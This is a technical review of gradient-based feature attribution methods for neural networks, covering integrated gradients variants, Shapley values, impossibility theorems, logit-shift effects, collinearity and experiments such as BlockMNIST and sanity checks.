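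Choi and colleagues tested six ImageNet networks. They replaced random sets of a quarter of the pixels and correlated each set's total attribution score with the resulting fall in the network's confidence. The average correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.11 across the networks for IG, and from 0.06 to 0.18 for the learned baseline. The learned baseline had a higher average correlation than IG on every network, but neither predicted the effects of replacement well.

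### Points on the path that resemble no real input

With a black baseline, IG computes gradients on darkened copies of the input photograph. If the baseline is another photograph, the intermediate images look like double exposures. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the output for the correct class rose early on the path from black and then flattened. Most of the attribution therefore came from nearly black images, which are unlike the training data.

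The output need not rise steadily along the path. Choi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between position on the path and confidence in the class, where 1 means a steady rise. For ordinary IG, it averaged 0.69 on a ResNet-18 and 0.28 on an EfficientNet. Completeness holds regardless, because it depends only on the path's two endpoints. Two networks that agree on every real photograph could still receive different scores because they behave differently on darkened ones.

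Guided Integrated Gradients keeps the same baseline and input but moves the features with the smallest derivatives first, to avoid accumulating noise where the gradient is steep. The path now depends on the model, so the method is no longer linear. An example is F = x₁x₂ + 10x₁ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with a rule that always moves the feature with the smaller derivative. The derivatives are x₂ + 10 and x₁, so x₂ moves first, while its derivative is 0, and then x₁ moves. The scores are (11, 0). Applied to the two terms separately, the same rule gives (½, ½) and (10, 0), which add up to (10.5, 0.5). x₂ scores 0 on the whole function, although setting it to zero lowers the output by 1. The rule also breaks affine scale invariance, since changing a feature's units changes its derivative and can change the order of moves.

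*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) uses gradients to construct both the path and the baseline. It starts with the input image and repeatedly adjusts it so that the activations in the network's second-to-last layer move closer to those of a reference image from another class. The steps form the path, and the last image is the baseline.

Their toy example is max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at (3, 3). Straight-line IG from (0, 0) gives x₂ a score of zero, which they call counterintuitive. Their own path ends at (0, 1) and gives x₂ some credit. Yet setting x₂ alone to 0 or 1 leaves the output at 3, so IG's zero is the correct effect of replacing x₂. The nonzero score makes sense if the question is which inputs had to change for the output to fall from 3 to 0, since both did.

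On ImageNet, Zhuo and Ge added or removed pixels in order of their scores and measured the area under the resulting confidence curve:

| Method | Adding pixels (higher is better) | Removing pixels (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.476 | 0.205 |
| Guided IG, black baseline | 0.545 | 0.212 |
| Straight paths from sampled images | 0.557 | 0.116 |
| IG² | 0.656 | 0.115 |

In the removal test, replacing the black baseline with sampled images gives nearly all the improvement, even when the path stays straight. IG² is clearly ahead only in the test that adds pixels. On a text dataset the differences are tiny, and in the adding test IG scores 0.937 and IG² scores 0.942.

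Zhuo and Ge claim completeness, dummy, symmetry and implementation invariance for their method, but not linearity. They restate some of the axioms in terms of the second-to-last layer. Two networks with identical outputs can have different activations in that layer, and so different paths and scores, which violates the original axiom of implementation invariance.

**Paths through realistic images.** A generative network can keep the images between the baseline and the input plausible. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes Latent Integrated Gradients, which uses a generator trained alongside the classifier. The generator edits the input into a realistic image for which the classifier's output is near zero. The method then moves between the two images in the generator's internal code and collects the classifier's gradients on the images along the way.

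The formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its total change from baseline to input. On a curved path, this loses completeness. If F = x₁x₂ and the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is (t, t²), the formula gives scores of ⅓ and ½, which sum to ⅚ instead of 1. Multiplying each gradient by the step taken at that point would make the scores sum to 1, but they would still depend on the generator as well as the classifier.

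### When one input is a copy of another

Realistic paths deal with one consequence of correlated inputs. Another is that a feature can carry information about the output without the model using it. Janzing and colleagues give the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where x₂ always equals x₁ and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average output is ½ and the output at (1, 1) is 1, which leaves a difference of ½ to explain.

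Shapley values divide the ½ difference between the output and its expected value by averaging each feature's contribution over the orders in which the features can become known. This requires a rule for filling in the features that are not yet known. *Conditioning* fills them in with values that are likely given the known ones. If x₂ comes first, learning that x₂ = 1 implies that x₁ = 1, so the expected output rises from ½ to 1. If x₁ is already known, x₂ adds nothing, so x₂ gets an average of ¼, and x₁ also gets ¼. *Intervening* sets x₂ to 1 and draws x₁ from its usual distribution, regardless of x₂. The expected output stays at ½, so x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets the full ½.

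Janzing and colleagues argue that intervening is the right rule for explaining a model. They distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers that someone feeds into the program. The true features x₁ and x₂ may have a common cause, or one may cause the other, but the input numbers are what cause the output, and a user can change one number without changing the other. The expected output after setting some inputs by hand is therefore the average of f with those inputs fixed and the rest drawn from their usual joint distribution. Computing this average doesn't require knowing how the true features are causally related.

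The argument seems right when the question is about the model, but intervening produces combinations such as (0, 1), which never occur in the data. This is harmless when f is written out, but training doesn't determine what a network does with such combinations. Hentschel describes the opposing view, that explanations should stay with realistic combinations even though the necessary conditional distributions are hard to estimate. Straight-line IG follows the interventional approach, because it takes derivatives of f itself. With a baseline of (0, 0), it gives attributions of (1, 0).

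### Giving credit to upstream causes

*Causal Integrated Gradients* is for users who want to know which features drive the others. For example, a network trained on gene activity may rely on genes at the end of a chain of regulation, while a biologist wants to find the *transcription factors* that switch them on. The user supplies a graph of which features cause which. A second model learns to predict each feature from its direct causes, and the method treats whatever that model cannot predict as belonging to the feature itself.

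The causal version of IG evaluates gradients at the same points on the straight line as IG, but divides the credit differently. Suppose the model outputs x₂, and x₂ equals 0.8x₁ plus a part of its own. At x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 9, with a zero baseline, IG gives (0, 9). The causal version gives x₁ credit for the 8 it contributes to x₂ (0.8 × 10) and leaves 1 for x₂. The scores still add up to 9, but this version violates the dummy axiom by design, since x₁ gets credit although the model doesn't use it.

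If x₂ causes x₁ in the example from Janzing and colleagues, the method reverses IG's answer:

| Scores for f = x₁ at (1, 1) | x₁ | x₂ | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG from (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | Why this output and not the one at (0, 0)? |
| Shapley value, intervening | ½ | 0 | Which numbers fed to the model moved the output from its average? |
| Shapley value, conditioning | ¼ | ¼ | How much does learning each value change the expected output? |
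| Causal Integrated Gradients | 0 | 1 | Which upstream feature drives what the model reads? |

The synthetic benchmark used random causal graphs with 100 to 1,000 features and a linear model fitted to a target that depended on a fifth of them. It compared each method's ranking of the features with a ranking by causal effect, which is the change in expected output when a feature is set to its actual value instead of its baseline value and the features downstream respond. For features with no causes of their own, the correlation was nearly perfect. Causal Shapley values came close but took much more computation, and IG was far behind.

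IG did poorly because it was compared with reference effects that include downstream responses, which IG leaves out by design. The restriction to features without causes also matters. In the small example above, setting x₁ from 0 to 10 raises the output by 8, which matches its score. Setting x₂ from 0 to 9 raises the output by 9, but its score is 1. Over all features, the method still ranked effects better than its competitors. The main runs gave it the true causal mechanisms, but it did almost as well with mechanisms learned from data.

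In gene-expression tests on simulated cells, the method was best at recovering the transcription factors that drove the simulation. The next test used a network trained on real blood cells to predict, from 6,941 genes, whether a cell had been exposed to interferon-β, a signal that triggers antiviral defences. Because the true graph is unknown, one was assembled from a database of published gene interactions. The method ranked transcription factors that responded to the signal higher than IG and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation to Shapley values) did, with an enrichment score two to three times as large.

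A second check reversed the ranking of the methods. It covered the ten genes that each method ranked highest in each cell type. For IG and DeepSHAP, 94–100% of these genes differed in activity between exposed and unexposed cells, compared with 34–52% for the causal method. According to the paper, IG finds the genes that respond most strongly, while the causal method finds the regulators behind the response, whose own activity often changes little. That is plausible, though a method that moves credit upstream will tend to favour regulators anyway. The paper addresses this worry by showing that the causal method's scores follow each simulated cell's stage of development and do not merely reproduce the graph.

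The results depend on the graph. Removing or reversing edges made them worse, while adding false edges did little harm. If a common cause is missing from the graph, the direct scores of the features it affects include its influence. The paper describes the method as "true to the data rather than to the model" and advises against using it to debug a network. Someone who wants to know whether a network relies on a faulty measurement needs a method that gives zero to inputs the network ignores.

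## Proofs that attributions can mislead

IG gives every feature a definite score once the user has fixed a baseline and a path. People often use this score to guess how a small change to the input would affect the model's output, such as whether a slightly higher income would help a loan applicant. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that for many kinds of model this guess can be no better than random guessing. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including IG and the SHAP family of methods, which compute or estimate Shapley values.

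### Two functions with the same score

An example with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 shows the idea. The first function is f(x) = x. The second, g, rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls linearly to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling beyond it. Both functions output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Because there is only one feature, every complete method attributes the whole difference to it, giving it a score of 1 in both cases. For g, IG gets this score by averaging a slope of +4 over the first half of the path and −2 over the second.

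| Quantity at x = 1 | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | −2 |
| IG from a zero baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Fall in output when x is set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in output when x rises to 1.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

The score of 1 alone is not enough to tell whether raising x will raise or lower the output. The score is exactly x's share of the difference, and here it is also the exact effect of setting x to 0. It fails only as a guide to what happens near x = 1. Setting x to 0 and running the model again wouldn't reveal that either.

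If the model also has other features and adds some function of them to f(x₁) or g(x₁), IG and the Shapley value still give x₁ a score of 1 in both cases.

### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The user wants to decide between two claims about the model near the input, such as "a small rise in income raises the output" and "a small rise in income lowers it". The user sees the attributions and applies some rule to them, which may involve chance. The *specificity* of the rule is its lowest probability of answering "raises" across all the models in the class for which that is true. Its *sensitivity* is its lowest probability of answering "lowers" across all the models for which that is true. A perfect rule would score 1 on both. A rule that ignores the attributions and answers "lowers" with probability p has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity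 of p, which add up to 1. The theorem is that for any complete and linear method, and any rule at all,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

This result rests on three assumptions. First, the competing claims concern only the model's behaviour in a small region around the input. Second, the class of models is rich enough that behaviour inside the region does not determine behaviour outside it. Piecewise linear functions with a few pieces suffice, and neural networks can easily represent those. Linear models are too simple, because their slope is the same everywhere and can be worked out from the IG score. Third, at least part of the baseline lies outside the region, because otherwise the behaviour inside would determine the difference in output between the input and the baseline.

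The proof generalises the example. It starts with one model for which "raises" is true and one for which "lowers" is true, and alters them away from the input until they get the same scores. Any rule that uses only the scores then answers "lowers" with the same probability p for both models. It is right with probability 1 − p on the first model and p on the second, so its worst-case accuracy can't exceed 1 − p when "raises" is true or p when "lowers" is true.

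The theorem also applies to the search for spurious features, where the user wants to know whether the model responds to a feature it should ignore. With a baseline of 0, x(1 − x) and a function that is always 0 both get a score of 0 at x = 1, but the slope of x(1 − x) there is −1. A score of 0 therefore doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. The theorem also applies to *recourse*, where the user wants to know what a person could change to get a different decision. If g were a lender's model and x the applicant's income, the applicant might take a score of +1 as a reason to earn slightly more, which would hurt the application.

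### How often the sign is wrong

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether such failures are common, so Bilodeau and colleagues also proved an average-case result. In a simple class of polynomial models, with a baseline whose mean is zero, complete and linear scores have the wrong sign for the local effect more than a quarter of the time.

How often the signs disagree depends on which models count as typical. For ax + bx² at x = 1, with a baseline of 0, the score is a + b and the slope is a + 2b. If a and b are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the signs disagree about 10% of the time. Nobody knows which distribution over polynomials most resembles trained networks, so neither this number nor the earlier one is a reliable estimate for real models.

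The experiments are more direct evidence. The preprint version, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), reports that complete and linear methods often performed close to random guessing in tests on networks trained on eight datasets. These networks were trained in the ordinary way and were not designed to defeat the methods.

The paper recommends stating the question precisely and then querying the model. In the example above, a single run at x = 1.1 distinguishes f from g. For recourse, the user can randomly sample changes that the applicant could realistically make. If 5% of such changes would reverse the decision, the chance that 60 random trials all miss is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Answering one specific question this way need not take more computation than IG, but answering a separate question about every pixel takes far more.

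### What the plain gradient guarantees

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the plain gradient is not complete. It distinguishes f from g, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it is reliable for small enough changes to the input.

In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) develop this into a set of guarantees for differentiable classifiers with continuous inputs. They first require that a positive score mean that a small increase in the feature raises the probability of the class and a small decrease lowers it, with the reverse for a negative score. The gradient meets this requirement, and no other method that meets it can give a score with the opposite sign to the gradient's. If the probability only rises or only falls as a feature increases, the sign of a nonzero gradient is correct for changes of any size.

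For other models, no score can have the right sign for changes of every size. Potyka and colleagues give the example of a detector that flags values far from zero, with output φ(x²), where φ is the logistic function. Increasing x from −0.5 to 0 lowers the output from 0.56 to 0.50, but increasing it from −0.5 to 1 raises the output to 0.73, so a score of either sign is wrong for one of these changes.

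They also consider the size of the score. Suppose the score s should predict the effect of a small change h in the inputs:

C(x + h) = C(x) + h·s + e(h), where e(h)/‖h‖ → 0 as h → 0

The gradient is the only s that satisfies this condition. The proof is short because the condition is essentially the definition of a derivative. Requiring local proportionality therefore amounts to requiring the gradient, and IG predicts small changes in this sense only where it equals the gradient.

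Potyka and colleagues tested several attribution methods by training logistic regression models, in which each feature's weight is known, and measuring the rank correlation between the weights and the methods' scores. One of the methods, LIME, fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input.

| Dataset | Gradient | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.166 |
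| Banknotes | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.073 |
| Breast cancer | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.272 |

The gradient had to score 1.000, because in logistic regression it equals the weights multiplied by a positive number that is the same for every feature. A SHAP score depends on how far the feature is from its average as well as on its weight, so a heavily weighted feature with an average value gets a score near zero. The low figures for SHAP therefore do not show that it computed its scores incorrectly, because the test measures the output's sensitivity to each feature, while SHAP divides the difference between the model's output for an input and its average output among the features.

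Smilkov and colleagues found that gradients are noisy even along a path of imperceptible changes to an image. So gradients' reputation for noise can't come entirely from people studying them on words and pixels, which are discrete, though Potyka and colleagues think that is the main reason.

### How small is small enough?

These guarantees hold within some distance of the input, but the user may not know that distance, which depends on the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) works out what a user can learn from a gradient under different assumptions about the model. The analysis starts with all the functions the user considers possible and keeps those that give the known output at the input. An explanation is *informative* if, for a random sample of other inputs, there is a nonzero chance that it rules out some outputs the remaining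 functions could give on that sample.

If the user knows only that the model is differentiable, its gradient is not informative. To prove this, Günther and colleagues take any function that gives the known output and change it in a tiny neighbourhood of the input until its gradient matches the one the user has seen. A finite random sample almost surely leaves some neighbourhood of the input empty, so the change can be confined to that neighbourhood, leaving every sampled output the same. The same argument works for the class of all polynomials and for smooth functions whose gradient has a maximum size. It also works when the user sees explanations for a finite number of inputs.

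Even a nearly linear function can have a misleading gradient. The function x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope at 0 is 11. At that slope, moving x from 0 to 0.01 would raise the output by 0.11, but the actual rise is about 0.0095.

The gradient becomes informative when there is also a limit on how fast it can change. If it changes by at most β per unit of distance, then using it to predict the effect of a step of length h gives an error of at most βh²/2. A slope s is therefore guaranteed to predict the sign of the effect correctly for any step shorter than 2|s|/β. With β = 2, a slope of 1 has this guarantee for steps shorter than 1. For the wavy function, β is 100,000, so its slope of 11 has the guarantee only for steps shorter than 0.00022.

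Gradients can therefore be reliable for small enough changes and still be uninformative to a user. A safe distance exists around any point where the slope is nonzero, but without a limit on β the user can't know whether a change of practical interest falls within it. ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient jumps, so no finite β applies to them. Günther and colleagues obtain similar results for piecewise linear functions, and they also show that a gradient is informative if it is known to be stable around the input. They suggest supplying information about stability along with the explanation. However, their definition counts an explanation as informative even if it rules out only a few possibilities in a tiny region, which may be of little use to anyone.

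### Adding the same function to every logit

For a classifier, the gradient also depends on which output the user differentiates. The raw class scores are called *logits*, and the *softmax* function converts the logits zᵢ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function q(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(q(x)) cancels from the numerator and denominator. But it adds the gradient of q to the gradient of every logit, and q can be any differentiable function.

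Suppose that a classifier with two classes has the logits (3x₁, 0), and that someone adds 100x₂ to both. The logits become (3x₁ + 100x₂, 100x₂). At the input (1, 1), the results for the first class are:

| Quantity | Original logits | With 100x₂ added |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Gradient of the logit | (3, 0) | (3, 100) |
| IG of the logit, zero baseline | (3, 0) | (3, 100) |
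| Gradient of the probability | (0.136, 0) | (0.136, 0) |
| Gradient of the difference between logits | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |

The new gradient correctly describes the logit, which rises by 100 when x₂ rises by 1. But x₂ has no effect on the classification. The two networks give the same probabilities for every input, yet one attribution map would show x₂ as irrelevant and the other would show it as dominant. IG's implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because the axiom applies only to networks that compute the same function, and the two logit functions differ.

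Checking the attribution by intervention can mislead in the same way. Setting x₂ to zero lowers the logit by 100, which seems to confirm that x₂ matters. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that pixel-deletion tests measure the change in probability or accuracy rather than in a logit.

The difference between two logits avoids this problem, since (z₁ + q) − (z₂ + q) = z₁ − z₂. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it depends only on what the classifier predicts. Gradients of the probability and of the training loss are also unaffected by the shift, but they shrink as the classifier becomes confident. In the example, the slope of the probability is only 0.136 because the probability is already close to 1, whereas the slope of the difference remains 3. With more than two classes, someone has to choose what to subtract, which might be the logit of the runner-up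 class or the average of all the logits. This choice determines which comparison the attribution explains. For example, a feature that helps distinguish gazelles from trucks may not help distinguish gazelles from antelopes.

Srinivas and Fleuret then ask why the logit gradients of ordinary networks look so orderly if training doesn't constrain them. They propose that the logits also act as a rough model of the data. If exp(zᵢ(x)) is read as proportional to the probability density of images in class i, the gradient of zᵢ gives the direction in which the image would become more typical of that class. They hypothesize that the gradients look orderly when this implied density is close to the real one.

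They tested the idea by changing how they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. They added a term to the training objective, based on a technique called score matching, that pulled the implied density towards the data. The gradients became more structured and did better in tests of explanatory power, while training that pushed the density away from the data had the opposite effect. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2% with the setting used in the main experiments. So a gradient map that outlines the object may reflect what the network has learned about images of that class rather than how it tells the classes apart.

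Training can also restrict the shift in ways the softmax does not. In a linear classifier trained with a penalty on squared weights, the penalty is lowest when each feature's weights sum to zero across the classes. The logits in the example would become (1.5x₁, −1.5x₁), without the irrelevant x₂. Deep networks have no equally simple guarantee, and taking differences between logits takes almost no extra computation.

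### Rankings under collinearity

Attributions can also mislead when features are correlated, even if every score is correct for its own model. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ make identical predictions on real data, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Retraining the same kind of model with a different random seed may produce one of these models instead of the other.

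Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about rankings of features by their overall importance. They consider three properties:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the larger score in that model.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is *complete* if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, without ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom.

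No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if training can produce one model where j has the larger score and another where k does. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is also stable, that order is the same for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model where k scores higher.

The proof follows almost immediately once we accept that training produces some models that rank one feature higher and some that rank the other higher. Caraker and colleagues argue that training must produce both kinds when the features play symmetric roles in the data and the training procedure has no built-in preference between them. Each order then has a probability of one half. In their main experiment, they trained 50 boosted-tree models on a breast cancer dataset, using a different seed and data split each time, and ranked the features by their average absolute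 SHAP values. Two measurements of tumour size, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models. For neural networks the figure was 40%. Across all pairs of features, 37% changed order in more than 10% of comparisons for the boosted trees, and 87% did for the neural networks.

Some of this variation comes from the test rather than the models. With the data split held fixed, the share of unstable pairs for boosted trees fell from 37% to 23%. For the neural networks, recomputing approximate SHAP values for a single trained model made 11% of the pairs unstable, so most of the 87% seems to reflect real differences between networks. Correlation alone isn't enough to cause instability. Another pair of features, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped order only 2% of the time. The theorem also covers rankings based on average gradients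 or IG scores, but the rates were measured for SHAP and might differ for those methods.

The proposed remedy is to average the scores over many retrained models and report ties where features are interchangeable. On simulated data, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate to below 1%. On the cancer data, averages of 25 models still flipped the most unstable pair 30% of the time. The reported rate of zero for averages of 50 models is weak evidence, because the study had only 50 models to average. An average also describes the training procedure, so it can be wrong about the single model a bank or hospital uses.

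Caraker and colleagues wrongly summarise the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Integrated gradients (IG) has both properties. The theorem limits what a user can infer about one model from its scores, while the collinearity result limits how well a single ranking can describe many models.

**Features that cancel noise.** When features are correlated, an attribution method can also give a large score to a feature that has no statistical relationship with the outcome. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise, and x₂ is that noise alone. The best way to recover the signal is to compute x₁ − x₂, which has the gradient (1, −1), even though x₂ on its own carries no information about the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features *suppressor variables* and lists the gradient, IG and SHAP among the methods that give them nonzero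 importance. The nonzero score describes the model correctly, because raising x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1. But if the model were predicting a disease, a doctor would be wrong to conclude from the score that x₂ is associated with it.

### Whether trained models resemble the counterexamples

A natural reply to the worst-case theorems is that training tends to find particular functions, and there is no reason to expect a trained network to contain a wave of height 0.001 exactly where it would spoil the gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret note that in earlier studies, the input gradients of trained networks helped predict the response to larger changes in the image. Günther and colleagues cite work in which networks trained to withstand small changes in their inputs had gradients that people found easier to interpret. This fits their theorem, because such training discourages rapid changes in the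 output.

The reply is stronger against the wavy function than against g, which needs only one peak between the baseline and the input. Many real relationships have peaks or valleys. For example, Potyka and colleagues mention health risks that increase when weight or blood pressure is too low or too high. Choi and colleagues found that image classifiers also often fail to respond steadily along the path that IG follows. Given this evidence and the results on eight datasets, it is unsafe to assume that a trained model is simple enough for a feature's positive IG score to mean that a small increase in that feature will raise the output.

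Users can instead check the assumption by computing the gradient at several points near the input to see whether it is stable there, and by running the model on a few altered inputs to see whether the predicted changes occur. A developer looking for bugs may not need these checks, since a misleading score does little harm if the developer then tests the suspicion it raised. Günther and colleagues likewise see less of a problem in debugging and exploratory work than in legal or safety-critical settings, where the recipient has to rely on the explanation.

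The worst case is realistic in some of those settings, such as when a lender wants its model to appear harmless. The lender can choose among models with nearly the same predictions and publish the explanations of the one that looks best. It could also make the attributions look harmless by adding the same function to every logit, which would not change any decision. A rejected applicant who received only the attribution map could not detect this.

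## Experiments in which the right answer is planted

To test whether ordinary training produces networks with misleading gradients, researchers can build a dataset in which only certain inputs carry information about the label, train a network on it, and check whether the attributions fall on those inputs. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) did this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* to test the assumption behind many saliency maps that inputs with larger absolute gradients matter more to the prediction.

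### Digits and uninformative blocks

Each image in the BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a 0 or 1 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and this digit determines the class. The other, called the null block, contains a square pattern of lines that has nothing to do with the class. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

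Shah and colleagues trained the convolutional network ResNet-18 and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. Both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Setting the whole null block to zero almost never changed the prediction, yet the gradients highlighted both blocks.

Their explanation is *feature leakage*, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where informative features occur in other images. To test this, they made a second dataset in which the digit was always at the top. Gradients of networks trained on it highlighted the digit and were small in the null block. The same contrast appeared with other pairs of digits and with all ten. They also considered whether poor gradients might be left over from a network's random starting weights, but on four ordinary image datasets the gradients after training were at least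 ten times as large as those before, and uncorrelated with them.

The leaked gradients may still measure sensitivity correctly. A network that detects digits in both places may well respond to a faint stroke in the null block, and the gradient measures that response. But this doesn't show that the network used the null block to classify this particular image. Shah and colleagues accept that leakage seems natural in hindsight, but point out that people usually use a map to find the region that mattered in a particular image.

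IG, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and LRP also highlighted the null block in example images. Occluding one small patch at a time did too, which is surprising because occlusion directly measures the effect of replacing part of the input. A likely reason is that covering a patch can change the class score without changing the class. If so, BlockMNIST shows which block decides the class, but not how much of the score depends on each block.

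### A network that adds up every possible position

Shah and colleagues also prove that leakage can occur in a simpler dataset. Each input is a row of d blocks. One of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by +1 or −1, and that sign is the class. Every block also contains noise of size less than 1/(10d).

The theorem is about networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in the limit of infinitely many units. A network's *margin* is its lowest score for the correct class on any example, for weights of a fixed overall size. Earlier work proved that if gradient descent on such a network converges, it converges to a maximum-margin classifier. The theorem is that at least one maximum-margin classifier has a loss gradient with the same nonzero size on each of the first d/2 blocks and zero on the rest.

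In the simplest case there is no noise and the input is ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, and the others are all 0. Apart from a constant factor, the classifier in the proof is then

f(x) = ReLU(1 + s) − ReLU(1 − s), where s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

The output depends only on the sum s, so all five inputs have the same gradient. For the input (1, 0, 0, …), the gradient therefore cannot distinguish x₁, which carries the signal, from x₂, which doesn't. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output from 2 to 0, whereas setting x₂ to 0 changes nothing because it is already 0. IG from a zero baseline also separates the two here, giving x₁ the whole score of 2, because the empty positions equal the baseline. The null block in BlockMNIST contains strokes, which probably explains why IG leaked there.

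Shah and colleagues then trained MLPs with 10,000 hidden units on this small dataset. The gradients gave equal weight to the five possible positions, as the theorem predicts. A linear model has the same gradient for every input, so its gradient could not have shown which position held the signal in a particular input. The MLPs could have represented a function whose gradient does show this, but ordinary training did not produce one.

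### Retraining on the top-ranked and bottom-ranked pixels

Nobody knows in advance which pixels of an ordinary photograph are informative. For such images, Shah and colleagues designed a test called DiffROAR, which extends an earlier remove-and-retrain method. They first train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients. They then make two new datasets. One keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image and the other keeps only the bottom k%, with zeros everywhere else. Finally, they train a new network of the same architecture on each dataset and compare the test accuracies:

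DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A positive value means that the pixels with large gradients are more informative. A random ranking gives 0 on average. The results below are averages over five runs.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | MLP | Positive for every k below 100% | Positive, and 10–30 points higher at k = 10% |
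| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MLP | No better than a random ranking for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (photographs in ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |

The negative values mean that a new network learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients. That finding varies with the architecture. At k = 20%, three other convolutional networks scored about −5, 1 and 2 points after ordinary training, compared with about 15 after adversarial training. The ranking was of little use for any of the convolutional networks after ordinary training. Taking the sign of each pixel into account improved the ranking for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, but adversarially trained networks still did better.

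DiffROAR assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original one. This is questionable for photographs, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and a new network might use pixels that the original ignored. If every pixel carried the full information, every ranking would score 0, even one that correctly described the original network. Skipping the retraining avoids this assumption but tests the network on images unlike its training data. In that version the ordinary MLPs also passed, so the result depended on the architecture. BlockMNIST is therefore better evidence of leakage than DiffROAR, though its images are much less realistic.

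### Why adversarial training changes the gradients

*Adversarial training* means training a network on inputs that an attacker has altered, within a set limit, to increase its error. On BlockMNIST, the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted the digit and suppressed the null block.

The ten-number example suggests why. Suppose the attacker can change each number by up to 0.35. Starting from (1, 0, 0, …), lowering each of the first five numbers by 0.35 reduces their sum from 1 to −0.75, and the classifier that adds them up gets the class wrong. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads instead to a function that, apart from a constant factor, is

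f(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1)], summed over the first five inputs

Each position now has its own pair of units, which ignore values between −⅓ and ⅓. On the attacked input, x₁ = 0.65 contributes 0.95 and the other four contribute −0.05 each, so the output is 0.75 and the network still predicts the correct class. On the original input, only x₁ is beyond the threshold, so the gradient is 3 for x₁ and 0 for everything else. Gradients don't leak into empty positions when a network ignores small changes there.

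They prove that this function has the right gradient, but not that training finds it. Adversarially trained networks with 50,000 hidden units did develop the kind of weights and thresholds the conjecture predicts. The conjecture is about attack limits close to 0.5, but with the published formula, lowering all five numbers by 0.5 gives an output of 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = −1.5, which is the wrong class. Higher thresholds would fix this, so the mechanism remains plausible.

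Researchers had already noticed a connection between robustness and readable gradients. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) found that penalising large input gradients during training made the gradients look more interpretable, while adversarial training helped only slightly, with both results judged by eye. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proposes an explanation based on robustness to changes that move an input away from realistic data.

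However, adversarial training changes the network, not the attribution method. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, it also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. So a clean attribution map from a robust network is no evidence about the ordinary network that a hospital or bank already uses.

### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

A network with random weights provides another known answer, because it has learned nothing about the labels. If its attribution map looks the same as the trained network's, the map can't be showing what training taught the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made this comparison in three ways:

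- *Cascading randomisation* replaces the weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and compares the new map with the original after each step.
- *Independent randomisation* replaces the weights of one layer and leaves the others as they were.
- *Label randomisation* trains a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares the two networks' maps for the same test images.

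They ran the first two tests on an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet and on smaller networks trained on digits and clothing, and used the smaller networks for the third. The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. GradCAM weights the activations in the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the GradCAM map. In the cascading test, these two maps did not change, however much of the network was random.

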